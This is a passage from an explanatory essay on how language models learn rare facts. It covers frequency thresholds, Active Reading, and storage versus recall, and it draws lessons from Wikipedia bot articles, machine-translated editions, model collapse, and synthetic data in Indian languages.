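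Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for the model's limited capacity. Using more capacity to predict web text improves the predictions, but with diminishing returns. If $M$ is the model's capacity, the loss on web text is roughly $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants, so one more unit of capacity lowers it by $\alpha A / M^{\alpha+1}$. A unit of capacity used to memorise a fact lowers the loss on the biographies by $p$, the probability that the fact comes up in them.

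If biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, memorising the fact reduces the total loss more than improving on web text only when

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

For small $r$, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is therefore

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Below that frequency, the model does better on its training objective by not learning the fact, even if it has room for all the biographies. The invented people all appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they cross it at different points, which would explain why Kandpal and colleagues saw a smooth rise instead of a jump. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less visible with real collections, although a single fact could still go unlearned if it is too rare.

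They tested the formula with 10,000 invented people, some mentioned much more often than others. The threshold fell as models grew, with an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. The pattern also roughly held for real facts in three families of open models, though the slope differed between families. For these facts, the researchers had to use Wikipedia page views in place of true frequencies.

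The formula assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, which real training may not do. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to interference, because updates from unrelated documents change the same weights and overwrite rare facts. They added blocks of parameters to a model and trained each block only on documents about similar topics. A standard model with 1.4 billion parameters knew the atomic numbers of 17% of the elements its training text mentioned least. With the extra blocks, accuracy was 83%.

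So the documents about those elements were sufficient, but the standard model had failed to learn from them. But the group contains only about 24 elements, and smaller models gained just 5 or 6 points on broader tests of specific knowledge. The extra blocks also add capacity, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from less interference.

### Fewer people or shorter text

The simplest way to get past the threshold is to give the biographies a larger share of the training text, but that leaves a smaller share for everything else. At a 30% share, the 410-million-parameter model scored about 2 points lower on general tests and had still learned the facts about almost none of the 1.28 million people. Gu and colleagues therefore tried two ways to make each fact appear more often without raising the share.

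One approach was to drop some people's biographies at random. When they kept a quarter of the biographies, the model got 24% of the facts right, out of a total that included facts about the people they had dropped. Keeping half raised this to 37%, and keeping 56.25% raised it to 40%. But at 62.5%, accuracy fell back to nearly zero, because going from 720,000 people to 800,000 had made each one too rare for the model to learn.

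Wikipedia doesn't have this problem, because adding a biography doesn't erase the existing ones. But a curator with a fixed share of the training text could add so many neglected people that the model learned about none of them. Dropping some people avoids this, but it is an awkward way to fix a coverage gap, since someone must again decide whom to leave out.

The other method, compact knowledge mixing, keeps every biography and adds very short versions of the same facts, so that each fact takes fewer tokens and appears more often. Gu and colleagues tested both methods on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on text that was 10% biographies. Dropping half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding one-line summaries equal to 10% of the biographies' length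 also quadrupled the number, and raising the summaries to 30% increased it 20-fold.

The summaries contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation. From such a summary, a model could learn that someone was a Rwandan politician, but not what the person did in office.

The threshold also affects how developers choose data. They often test a mixture on a small model first because that takes less compute. If the facts are below the small model's threshold, the biographies will look useless, even though a larger model might have learned the facts.

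### Ten thousand biographies in ten trillion tokens

Suppose a campaign writes 10,000 biographies of 500 tokens each, and a developer adds them to a training collection of 10 trillion tokens. The biographies add 5 million tokens, or 0.00005% of the collection. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an open model that Gu and colleagues use as an example. If each biography states each fact once, no other document mentions the person, and training goes through the collection once, each fact appears once in 10 trillion tokens.

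The experiment with 1.28 million invented people gives a rough idea of how far that is from enough. At a 30% share, each biography came up about once every 430 million tokens, which was too rare for the 410-million-parameter model. At 40%, it came up about once every 320 million tokens, which was enough. Over 10 trillion tokens, that works out at between 23,000 and 31,000 mentions. The table extends this to larger models using the measured exponent of 1.15:

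| Model size (parameters) | Mentions needed in 10 trillion tokens | Share of the collection for all 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 23,000 to 31,000 | up to 1.6% |
| 4.1 billion | 1,700 to 2,200 | up to 0.1% |
| 41 billion | 120 to 160 | up to 0.008% |
| 410 billion | 8 to 11 | up to 0.0006% |

Only the first row comes directly from an experiment, and the numbers in the other rows are probably too low. The invented biographies were short and uniform, which makes them easy to learn. BLOOM-176B answered only a quarter of questions correctly when ten training documents covered the answer. Its training collection was far smaller than 10 trillion tokens, so those ten documents were a much larger share of it. The true numbers for large models and ordinary prose could easily be ten or a hundred times higher.

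Still, a single mention is not enough in any row, and the extra mentions take up little of a large model's collection. A hundred versions of each biography would make up 0.005% of it.

Models also have enough storage space for these facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and calculates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits. If each biography has 20 facts of 10 bits, all 10,000 come to 2 million bits, which would fit in a million parameters at the lower estimate. Even a model with 8 billion parameters has thousands of times that capacity. The difficulty is getting the model to use some of it for these particular people during training.

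### Active Reading

Repeating a document is the cheapest way to make its facts more frequent, but it works badly. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a study from Meta, compared it with several ways of rewriting the same documents. Their own method has two steps:

1. Give a language model a document and ask it for ways to study that particular text. For a history article it might suggest a timeline, and for a scientific one a comparison with a related concept.
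2. Apply each suggestion to the document separately, producing a new text each time, and train on the results.

One version of the prompt is only a request for ways to learn and remember the document. Another mentions an upcoming trivia competition. The model first writes questions covering everything in the document, then suggests a way to memorise each kind of answer.

The test consisted of 3,449 obscure questions from a set called SimpleQA, each with at least one Wikipedia article as a source. Lin and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on those articles or on texts generated from them:

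| Further training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63% |
| Active Reading, trivia prompt | 66% |

The same model without further training also scored 66% when given the relevant article. Active Reading therefore worked as well as providing the article, at least for a model of this kind. A larger, better-trained model scored 91% with the articles.

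Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words, or more than a million for every question in the test, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers would have written one article.

When Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions, the texts from the different methods contained similar numbers of the answers. The generated questions and answers contained the most, but training on them worked less well than Active Reading. Variety seems to matter more than coverage. The Active Reading texts repeated one another's wording less, and accuracy kept improving as the researchers generated more of them, while paraphrasing soon stopped helping. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse (62%) with study texts written by a 70-billion-parameter model than with texts it had written itself.

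Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, tested the effect of variety directly by training tiny models on an artificial language. They inserted 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, into sequences from ten templates, and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. More templates slowed learning at first. But with very few templates, some models could recall a fact only in the contexts they had trained on, and further training did not fix this. With limited training time, a moderate number of templates worked best. Real language is far more complicated, but the result supports the idea that a model learns more from a hundred different accounts of a minister's career than from a hundred copies of one account.

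All of the study texts came from a source document, which limits the false statements a model might add when it writes about an obscure subject.

### From a few thousand articles to six million

The 66% came from training on about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added study texts for four times and then sixteen times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially, although the training still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia.

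They raised the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, to 30 times its previous value. They also mixed in much more general text, along with study texts from the rest of Wikipedia. In a series of runs, they kept the number of training steps on the original articles at 5,000 while cutting those articles' share of the training text from 80% to 2.5%. Accuracy was poor at first, and one of these models, asked about a 2010 award, named someone who had won it in another year. As the share of other text grew, accuracy recovered to its original level.

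Lin and colleagues don't know why the general text helped. It may have restored abilities that the higher learning rate had damaged, or made the model better at absorbing new facts. The amount of general text, the amount of Wikipedia study text and the total length of training always rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

This recovery is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that a smaller share meant less learning, because Lin and colleagues were teaching the model far fewer articles. With roughly 6,000 articles sharing 2.5% of the training text, each one made up about one in every 240,000 tokens. In the experiment with invented people, each biography made up about one in every 3.2 million tokens when the model learned it. Each article's share was therefore about 13 times as large as each biography's, and the model was 20 times the size.

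For the final model, WikiExpert, the researchers generated a trillion tokens from all 6 million articles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these and an equal amount of general text, going through both four times. The model's score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The gain was much smaller than the jump to 66% on the questions about a few thousand articles.

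Limited capacity may be part of the reason. At 2 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or about 2,700 bits for each Wikipedia article. That is enough for a couple of hundred simple facts, but only if the model stores nothing else, not even grammar. WikiExpert's scores in other areas also fell, from 48.0 to 39.4 on a programming test and from 54.4 to 48.6 on a mathematics test.

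By these figures, a curator with 10,000 biographies has a much easier task than someone trying to teach a model all of Wikipedia. WikiExpert's training set had about 167,000 generated tokens per article. At that rate, the study texts for the new biographies would total 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.017% of a 10-trillion-token collection.

### Stored but hard to recall

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their thresholds don't apply directly to the largest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and distinguished whether a model had stored a fact from whether it could recall it.

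To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage up to just before the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the passage's order, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at that club.

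GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without extended reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Smaller models were missing many more of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The passage may also have contained clues. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more reliable, because the same rules applied to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without extended reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored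 rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts, but the model still recalled a smaller share of them.

Kandpal and colleagues were much more pessimistic. From the trend in 2022, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions (their introduction gives $10^{15}$). Current models' ability to store facts, at least those on Wikipedia, has improved much faster than that estimate suggests.

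But even the least-viewed Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, since developers favour Wikipedia and other sites copy it. Li's test covers less prominent facts, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of evidence about their work, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer these reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

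Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. Some of the relationship with size arises because Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. That filter doesn't explain the lack of improvement in newer models of the same size.

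*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found large gaps in even the biggest models' answers. It tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts with more than one verified account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.5% of the time on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.4% of the time. The strongest models could nearly always give at least one of the verified accounts, so they were more likely to leave some out than to miss all of them.

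The texts a curator needs therefore depend on how much has already been written about the subject. If it has a Wikipedia article, a large model has probably stored the main facts, and more copies of the article are unlikely to help much. Varied texts and practice questions might help, because they train the model to produce the facts in new contexts. If hardly anyone has written about the subject, the model probably hasn't stored the fact, and the curator needs new documents, in enough versions for the model to learn it.

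The storage test is a cheap way to tell these cases apart before paying for any text. A tester takes a passage about the minister that was probably in the training data, cuts it off just before a hard-to-guess fact, and has the model continue it. If the model gives the right name or date but fails when asked directly, the problem is recall. If it fails at both, the fact is probably missing from its weights.

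## Filling gaps in bulk: bots, machine translation and synthetic data

In 2025, English Wikipedia gained 18,164 biographies of women. In 2014, a program called Lsjbot was writing about 10,000 articles a day for Wikipedias in other languages, so it could have matched that total in two days. A program can work through any list of missing subjects if someone supplies the facts, but it writes much faster than anyone can read.

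Wikipedia's editors have dealt with bulk-generated text for more than twenty years. Developers of language models face the same problem when they generate synthetic data to make up for a lack of real documents.

### Articles written from tables

A bot is a program that edits Wikipedia automatically. The first one began editing in 2002 and wrote articles from US census results, according to Reeves and Simperl's review *Machines in the Margins* (2025). It covered more than 30,000 US places. For each row of a table, bots of this kind put the place's name, population and other figures into the same set of sentences and publish the page.

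Bulk creation worked for the census articles. The figures came from a national statistics office, and the articles were in a language that the site's many editors read fluently. Anyone who knew one of the towns could correct its page, and editors have since added history and local detail to many of the pages. Coverage was also more even than volunteers would have made it, since a poor town got the same kind of article as a rich one.

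The bot's coverage was even only within the United States. It added 30,000 articles about the country to English Wikipedia because it had a good table of American places to use. Bulk creation fills gaps for which somebody has already built a database, and those are often not the worst gaps.

Editors also can't count on others to improve a bot's short articles later. Reeves and Simperl cite research finding that more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improved in quality. They report that programs wrote over half of the articles on the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, and that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality on the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia.

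### One bot on three Wikipedias

Sverker Johansson built Lsjbot to write short articles about species and places from online databases. He used it on the Swedish Wikipedia and on the Wikipedias in Waray and Cebuano, two languages of the Philippines. About 20 million people speak Cebuano, including Johansson's wife, but he is not fluent in it. He defended the bot partly as a remedy for bias, arguing that Wikipedia otherwise reflects the interests of the young white men who write most of it.

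The bot's articles reflected the contents of its databases instead of those interests. In July 2015, 96% of the 1.2 million articles on Cebuano Wikipedia were about living things. People in the Philippines seem to have made little use of them. In March 2021, 90% of the country's Wikipedia page views went to the English edition, and only about 11% of Cebuano Wikipedia's views have come from the Philippines, fewer than from China or the United States.

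The same program had very different results on the three sites, which also differ greatly in how many people are there to check its work:

| Wikipedia | Articles (2026) | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 2.63 million | 4,560 | about 580 |
| Waray | 1.27 million | 80 | about 16,000 |
| Cebuano | 6.12 million | 245 | about 25,000 |

If every active user read ten articles a day, the Swedish group would finish in about two months and the Cebuano group in about seven years.

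Swedish Wikipedia editors at first welcomed Lsjbot, then found duplicates, outdated information and poor sourcing in its articles. They began deleting articles faster than they created them, and the total fell from 3.8 million in 2016 to under 2.8 million by the end of 2021. Waray editors could not agree on whether to allow automatic articles, and Lsjbot stopped creating them there. On Cebuano Wikipedia, people found factual and grammatical errors in many pages, but a 2018 proposal to delete everything and start again got little support, and nearly all of the bot's articles are still there.

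Three sites are too few to prove that the number of editors caused the difference in results. But all three used the same bot, so its quality can't fully explain that difference.

### Translated drafts

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool shows an existing article beside a draft in another language, and for many languages it can fill the draft with machine translation. The user is supposed to correct the text before publishing it, so every article has at least one person who could check it. But the tool can't verify how well that person knows the language.

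Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, checked how common such articles are. The study covers 150 widely known concepts, such as iron, democracy and pilgrimage, in 20 languages. Chen audited 889 of the articles and flagged those created with the tool and those that bots had created or mostly edited. These made up 13.3% of the audited articles. The share was 7% or less in most European languages but 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles).

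Translation was filling a real gap, because without those 44 articles Swahili Wikipedia would have had usable articles on only 62 of the 150 concepts, unless someone had written them another way. The flags record how an article began, so they don't show that the Swahili is bad. They also miss translations made elsewhere and pasted in, and they identify bots only by usernames ending in "bot", so the true share of translated and bot-created articles could be higher.

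### Scots and Greenlandic

People can also produce text in bulk without knowing the language. In August 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, which had about 55,000 articles in 2018. The text was largely English with Scottish-looking spellings. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of Scots.

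Many people could have recognised the problem, but few of them edited the site. By 2014, one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the site, believing it was a practical joke. After newspapers reported the story, Scots speakers joined a review and editors deleted most of the teenager's articles. The site's article count had dropped to about 40,000 by 2021 and is now about 34,000. The director of the Scots Language Centre saw the sudden interest as a chance to build a better site.

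Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, which gives the Wikimedia Language Committee's reasoning. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental translation programs and later ones from tools such as Google Translate. These translations often contained nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, spent time finding and deleting them.

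On 12 September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the site and move any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers develop possible new editions. Greenlandic Wikipedia did have a competent checker, but that one person had to judge every page, and anyone with a translation program could add a page in a minute.

### An audit of the non-English Wikipedias

These cases became known because somebody noticed them. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, looked for similar problems across all the non-English editions. They ran the articles through three basic filters:

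1. Remove characters from scripts that the language doesn't officially use. This took out 3.37% of all characters. Assamese Wikipedia lost 6%, because many of its articles were almost entirely in English.
2. Remove articles whose text exactly matches another's. This affected only 1.01% of articles overall, but Yorùbá Wikipedia lost almost 60%. Many of those pages contained nothing except the Yorùbá word for "reference".
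3. Remove near-duplicates, meaning articles that share at least 85% of their content by the similarity measure used in deduplication. This affected 28.33% of articles, which contained 8.18% of the characters.

Judging by the last pair of figures, the near-duplicates were on average less than a quarter as long as the other articles. Bots probably wrote most of them. Alshahrani and colleagues had earlier estimated that bots wrote 99% of the articles on Cebuano Wikipedia, 90% on Waray and 68% on Swedish. Across all the editions, the share of articles written by bots correlated at 0.63 with the share that the near-duplicate filter removed.

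An edition's size was a poor guide to its quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four groups by how much the filters removed. Swedish and Vietnamese, two of the larger editions, were in the third group, and Cebuano was in the fourth. But 113 editions in the languages with the least digital text were in the cleanest group.

Some of those 113 may be worse than they look. The filters detect repetition and foreign scripts, so a Wikipedia full of meaningless translations would pass if its articles differed enough from one another. Much of the Scots text would probably have passed too. An earlier study that Tatariya and colleagues cite found such problems by having people read the text. It concluded that non-native speakers appeared to have written the Yorùbá and Twi Wikipedias, which lacked the accents and other marks those languages need.

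### Training on less of Wikipedia

Tatariya and colleagues then tested whether models miss the removed text. They trained small models from scratch, each on a single language's Wikipedia, for 50 languages. For each language they compared the full Wikipedia, a random selection of articles, the text that passed the basic filters, and a still smaller version. To make the smallest version, they also removed articles with unusual values for length, variety of words or predictability. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

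| Test | Full Wikipedia | Random selection | Basic filters | Basic and extra filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Sorting news by subject | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sorting sentences by topic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The basic filters lowered scores very little on average, and some languages improved. Cebuano gained 12% in one test, which the researchers attribute mainly to removing bot articles. Yorùbá also improved after losing 65% of its Wikipedia. Random pruning lowered scores on the names and news tests by about 4 points, so the choice of which articles to remove mattered on those tests. On the sentence topics test, there is no evidence in the average scores that the filters chose better than chance.

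In the second experiment, the researchers took XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained it further on Wikipedias in languages it had not been trained on before. Filtering helped most with reading comprehension, where every language except Bambara improved, by an average of 5%. In the third, they trained new models on the 100 largest Wikipedias together, and most of the gains shrank. Haitian Creole, which had gained 9% from filtering in the second experiment, gained nothing. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, filtering generally made the models slightly worse, perhaps because most of the languages in that test already have clean Wikipedias.

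Overall, the amount of text removed did not correlate significantly with the change in accuracy. The audit therefore gives good evidence that developers can discard a lot of bot text without harming models, and weaker evidence that doing so improves them.

The models were also small and of an older type that fills in missing words. None of the tests covered the facts in the deleted articles. A model could get better at sorting Cebuano sentences by topic while losing its only source on a particular river in Mindanao. A developer trying to fill a coverage gap would need to test for that loss separately.

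### How a bad translation trains the next translator

For a small language, a poor Wikipedia can do more damage than a poor website, because so little other text exists. The concern is that errors could go round in a loop:

1. A weak translation program produces text in the language.
2. Somebody publishes it on Wikipedia or another website.
3. A developer collects the page as a sample of the language.
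4. The next translator or language model trains on it and learns its mistakes.
5. People use the new model to publish more.

The Greenlandic case documents the first two steps, and a study of Yiddish web text documents the third. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages that Google used to train a multilingual model. The study looked for web addresses showing that a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site. At least 29.8% of the documents, or 42,765, appeared to be machine translations. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet, so more than half of the supposedly Yiddish documents were apparently either machine-translated or in the wrong language.

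Wikipedia may also affect which pages end up in such collections. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used language-identification program was trained on Wikipedia text. If a language's Wikipedia consists mostly of bad translations, a program trained on it may label more bad translations as that language and miss text that its speakers write.

The evidence for the fourth step is thinner. XLM-R's score at sorting sentences by topic fell by 16% after further training on the Wikipedia in Meitei, a language of north-eastern India, and filtering the text made the drop smaller. But nobody has shown that machine translation caused the drop. Meitei has two scripts, and the test and the Wikipedia may have used different ones, which could also explain it.

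These findings come from different languages, so the complete loop, in which the output of one language's machine translator makes its successor worse, is an inference.

Some developers now create a short version of the loop deliberately. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that translates English into a small language and back again, and gets a reward when the result matches the original. Its authors warn that this can reinforce the model's own systematic errors, but they don't measure that risk. The model would get the full reward for an invented word as long as it translated that word back into the right English one.

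Simple arithmetic shows when the loop would be serious. Suppose each new translator makes fresh errors in a share $a$ of its sentences and also reproduces the errors in its training text. If a share $m$ of that text came from the previous translator and the rest is correct, the error rate changes from one generation to the next by

$$e_{k+1} = a + m\,e_k,$$

and it settles at $a/(1-m)$. With fresh errors in 5% of sentences and 30% machine text, it settles at about 7%. With 90% machine text, it settles at 50%. If speakers corrected half of the machine text before publishing it, the second figure would fall to about 9%.

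The numbers are invented, and real models don't copy every error. They tend to average out random mistakes and keep consistent ones. But the formula suggests that a fair amount of bad translation does much less harm in a language with plenty of human text than in one with very little.

### Model collapse and the replies

Researchers call the general version of this problem model collapse, in which models get worse over generations as each one trains on the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea well known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated from one generation to the next, but only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round.

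Rare content is the first to go. If a fact appears in a share $p$ of documents and a model generates $N$ new ones, the chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A fact expected to appear once on average in the new set has a 37% chance of being missing, in which case the next model has nothing to learn it from. For a fact expected to appear ten times, the chance of being missing is about 1 in 22,000. So the new set may omit a long-tail fact even if the model that generated the set could have produced it.

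Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They repeated this kind of experiment but added each generation's output to the existing text instead of replacing it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. They also worked out why in a simple statistical model, linear regression. With replacement, the error after $n$ generations is proportional to $n$. With accumulation, it is proportional to

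$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2},$$

which never exceeds about 1.64, however long the process continues.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is less reassuring. In the simplified models it studies, adding training data could eventually stop improving performance if even a small fixed share of the data was synthetic. Both results can be true, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling.

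The reply is fairly convincing for English, because human text makes up a large part of what developers have, and they keep it. It is less convincing for a language like Greenlandic, because accumulation only helps if there is good text to accumulate. The Scots articles also show that a language can have bad training data without model collapse, since those articles were wrong from the first version.

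Some researchers are therefore trying to identify machine-generated text and add more human text. In *AI-TraLow*, Oliver, Melero and colleagues (2026) describe a three-year project on small languages of Spain and Central America, among others. They name model collapse as a risk and are building classifiers to detect machine translations. They have also scanned 29 Mayan dictionaries and commissioned human translations of test sentences as a reliable standard for evaluating models.

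### Why templates serve readers better than models

Correct bot articles can also be nearly useless for training because so many of them repeat the same sentences. A 200-word article about a small town, written from census data, still helps someone who wants to know the town's population, even if 30,000 other pages have the same sentences.

A model that trains on all 30,000 pages gets much less from them. It soon learns the repeated sentences, and after that only the names and numbers are new. Each name or number appears once, in one fixed wording, which is probably far too little for the model to remember it.

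Deduplication may also remove many of the pages before training. Suppose a program compares articles by their five-word sequences, and two 200-word articles differ in three separate places, such as the town's name, its county and its population. Each changed word affects five sequences, so the articles share about 185 of 215 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 0.86, so a filter with a limit of 0.85 removes one. With a fourth difference, the similarity would be 0.82 and both would stay.

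Templated text has some uses in building models. Tatariya and colleagues mention that researchers working with Creole-language Wikipedias found the templated articles convenient for making a test set, because the same kind of fact always appeared in the same place.

Repetition in different words, by contrast, is more useful to a model than to a reader. If Wikipedia had fifty articles on the career of one Rwandan minister, editors would merge them, since a reader needs only one. A model would learn more from all fifty, as the Active Reading experiments showed.

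### Half a trillion tokens in ten Indian languages

Indian languages together make up less than 1% of Common Crawl. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Indian company Krutrim used language models to write about 540 billion tokens of training data in ten of these languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Oriya.

For most of the text, they gave a model a web page and asked it to write something based on the page, in formats ranging from textbook entries and blog posts to poems and moral stories. For another part, the model wrote from the point of view of an invented person, such as a young software engineer in Bangalore who goes to the gym at night. They also translated 30 million synthetic English documents, each into one randomly chosen language, so that the languages would not all receive the same content.

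People who read the languages first compared several models, and the results differed by language. For Oriya, only one of the three models did well enough to use. For Kannada, the best method was to write in English and then translate. A newer version of Meta's Llama did worse than an older one, so picking the newest model for all ten languages would have produced worse text.

Programs then checked the text for the wrong language, repetition and unnatural wording, and removed about 3% of it. That low figure could mean that the text was good or that the checks were lenient. One filter was a quality classifier with a reported accuracy of 98.9%, but it was trained on ratings by another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier reproduces Gemini's rating of, for example, a Tamil text, which a Tamil speaker might disagree with.

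Manoj and colleagues report that models trained on the synthetic text closely matched models trained on real text, including when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. This is useful for languages where real text runs out. They also cite evidence that models start to get worse when trained on the same data more than about four times, so developers can't simply keep repeating a small collection.

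It is less clear that the project filled gaps in what models know about India. Its most targeted part worked much like a redlist. The researchers collected more than 10,000 topics from Wikipedia's categories on India, removed those that resembled what they had already generated, and searched the web for documents about the rest. This produced 130 million tokens, or about 0.02% of the total. About 70% of the final text came from rewriting English web pages, some of which the researchers had chosen for their Indian subject matter. Producing more text in Tamil is much easier than producing more text about subjects that few people have written about in any language.

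### When bulk generation is safe

Filling gaps in bulk first requires a sound source of facts. The census bot had one, as did the language models that worked from reliable web pages. A model that writes about an obscure minister without consulting a source will probably fill the gaps with plausible inventions. The language needs a sound source too, because the Scots articles could have taught a model bad Scots even if their facts had been right.

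Unlike text for readers, training text also needs to state the same facts in many different ways, which repeats any mistakes in the source. If the source document gives the wrong year for a minister's appointment, a model will learn the wrong year far more effectively from a hundred versions than from the original alone. A developer should therefore have someone check the source before generating the versions.

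Somebody who knows the language then has to check a random sample of the output, since nobody can read 540 billion tokens. If a speaker reads $n$ texts and finds no serious errors, the share of texts with serious errors is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 300 texts, that limit is about 1%, whether the batch contains ten thousand texts or ten million. This works only if the sample is random and the reader would recognise an error. If the developer generated the text by several methods or in several languages, each method or language needs its own sample.

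Templates are even easier to check. Before Lsjbot repeated its Cebuano template sentences in millions of articles, a fluent speaker could have read them in an afternoon and then compared a few hundred pages with the database. Correcting a mistake at that stage means changing one line of code.

Some languages have no speaker available to check generated text. The Language Committee decided that Greenlandic was better off without a Wikipedia than with one that nobody could keep accurate. A developer who can't find a speaker can leave the generated text out of the training data until one has read some of it.

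## Whether an addition improves the subjects around it

*Orphan Articles* (Arora, West and Gerlach, 2023) reports that Wikipedia's 60 million articles contained 3.5 billion links to other Wikipedia articles in November 2022, or about 58 each. If a new paragraph drew readers and editors to the articles it links to, a campaign would achieve much more than adding the text its members wrote. Similarly, a developer would benefit if teaching a model about one minister also improved its answers about the rest of the cabinet. The evidence so far suggests that both effects are limited.

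### Two paragraphs about Spanish cities

Long articles tend to get more edits than short ones, but that doesn't show that text attracts editors, since a subject in the news may get both a longer article and more edits. *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by choosing at random which pages to expand.

The researchers took 60 medium-sized Spanish cities, each with a page on the French, German, Italian and Dutch Wikipedias. In August 2014 they expanded each city's page in two of the four languages and left the other two alone. Each expanded page gained photos and about 2,000 characters of text on topics such as the city's sights and culture, mostly translated from Spanish or English Wikipedia.

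One editor deleted all the Dutch additions within 24 hours. The text added in the other three languages mostly remained, which left 90 expanded pages and 90 unexpanded ones to compare.

Four years later, the expanded pages were still longer by about the amount the researchers had added. Apart from that text, they had grown an estimated 2.6% more than the other pages (95% confidence interval from 7% less to 12% more). Raters who compared the pages with their English counterparts found no difference between the two groups in how much the quality had improved since the experiment. An earlier simulation by Aaltonen and Seiler had suggested that an article's content could grow by about 45% because existing text attracts more text. The experiment rules out an effect that large for these pages, but it could have missed a gain of a few per cent.

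The direct effect was much larger. The added text lengthened a page by 23% on average, about as much as the pages in the sample grew on their own over the next four years. Growth also depended a lot on individual editors' enthusiasm. In August 2016, one editor added about 81,000 characters to the French page on Córdoba, some 40 times what the experiment had added to any page.

The expanded pages attracted more editing at first. In each of the first two years they had about 0.11 more editors a month than the other pages, but most of the extra edits only changed text that the researchers had added. There was no detectable difference in the third and fourth years. The early increase is also uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested.

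### Articles that students expanded

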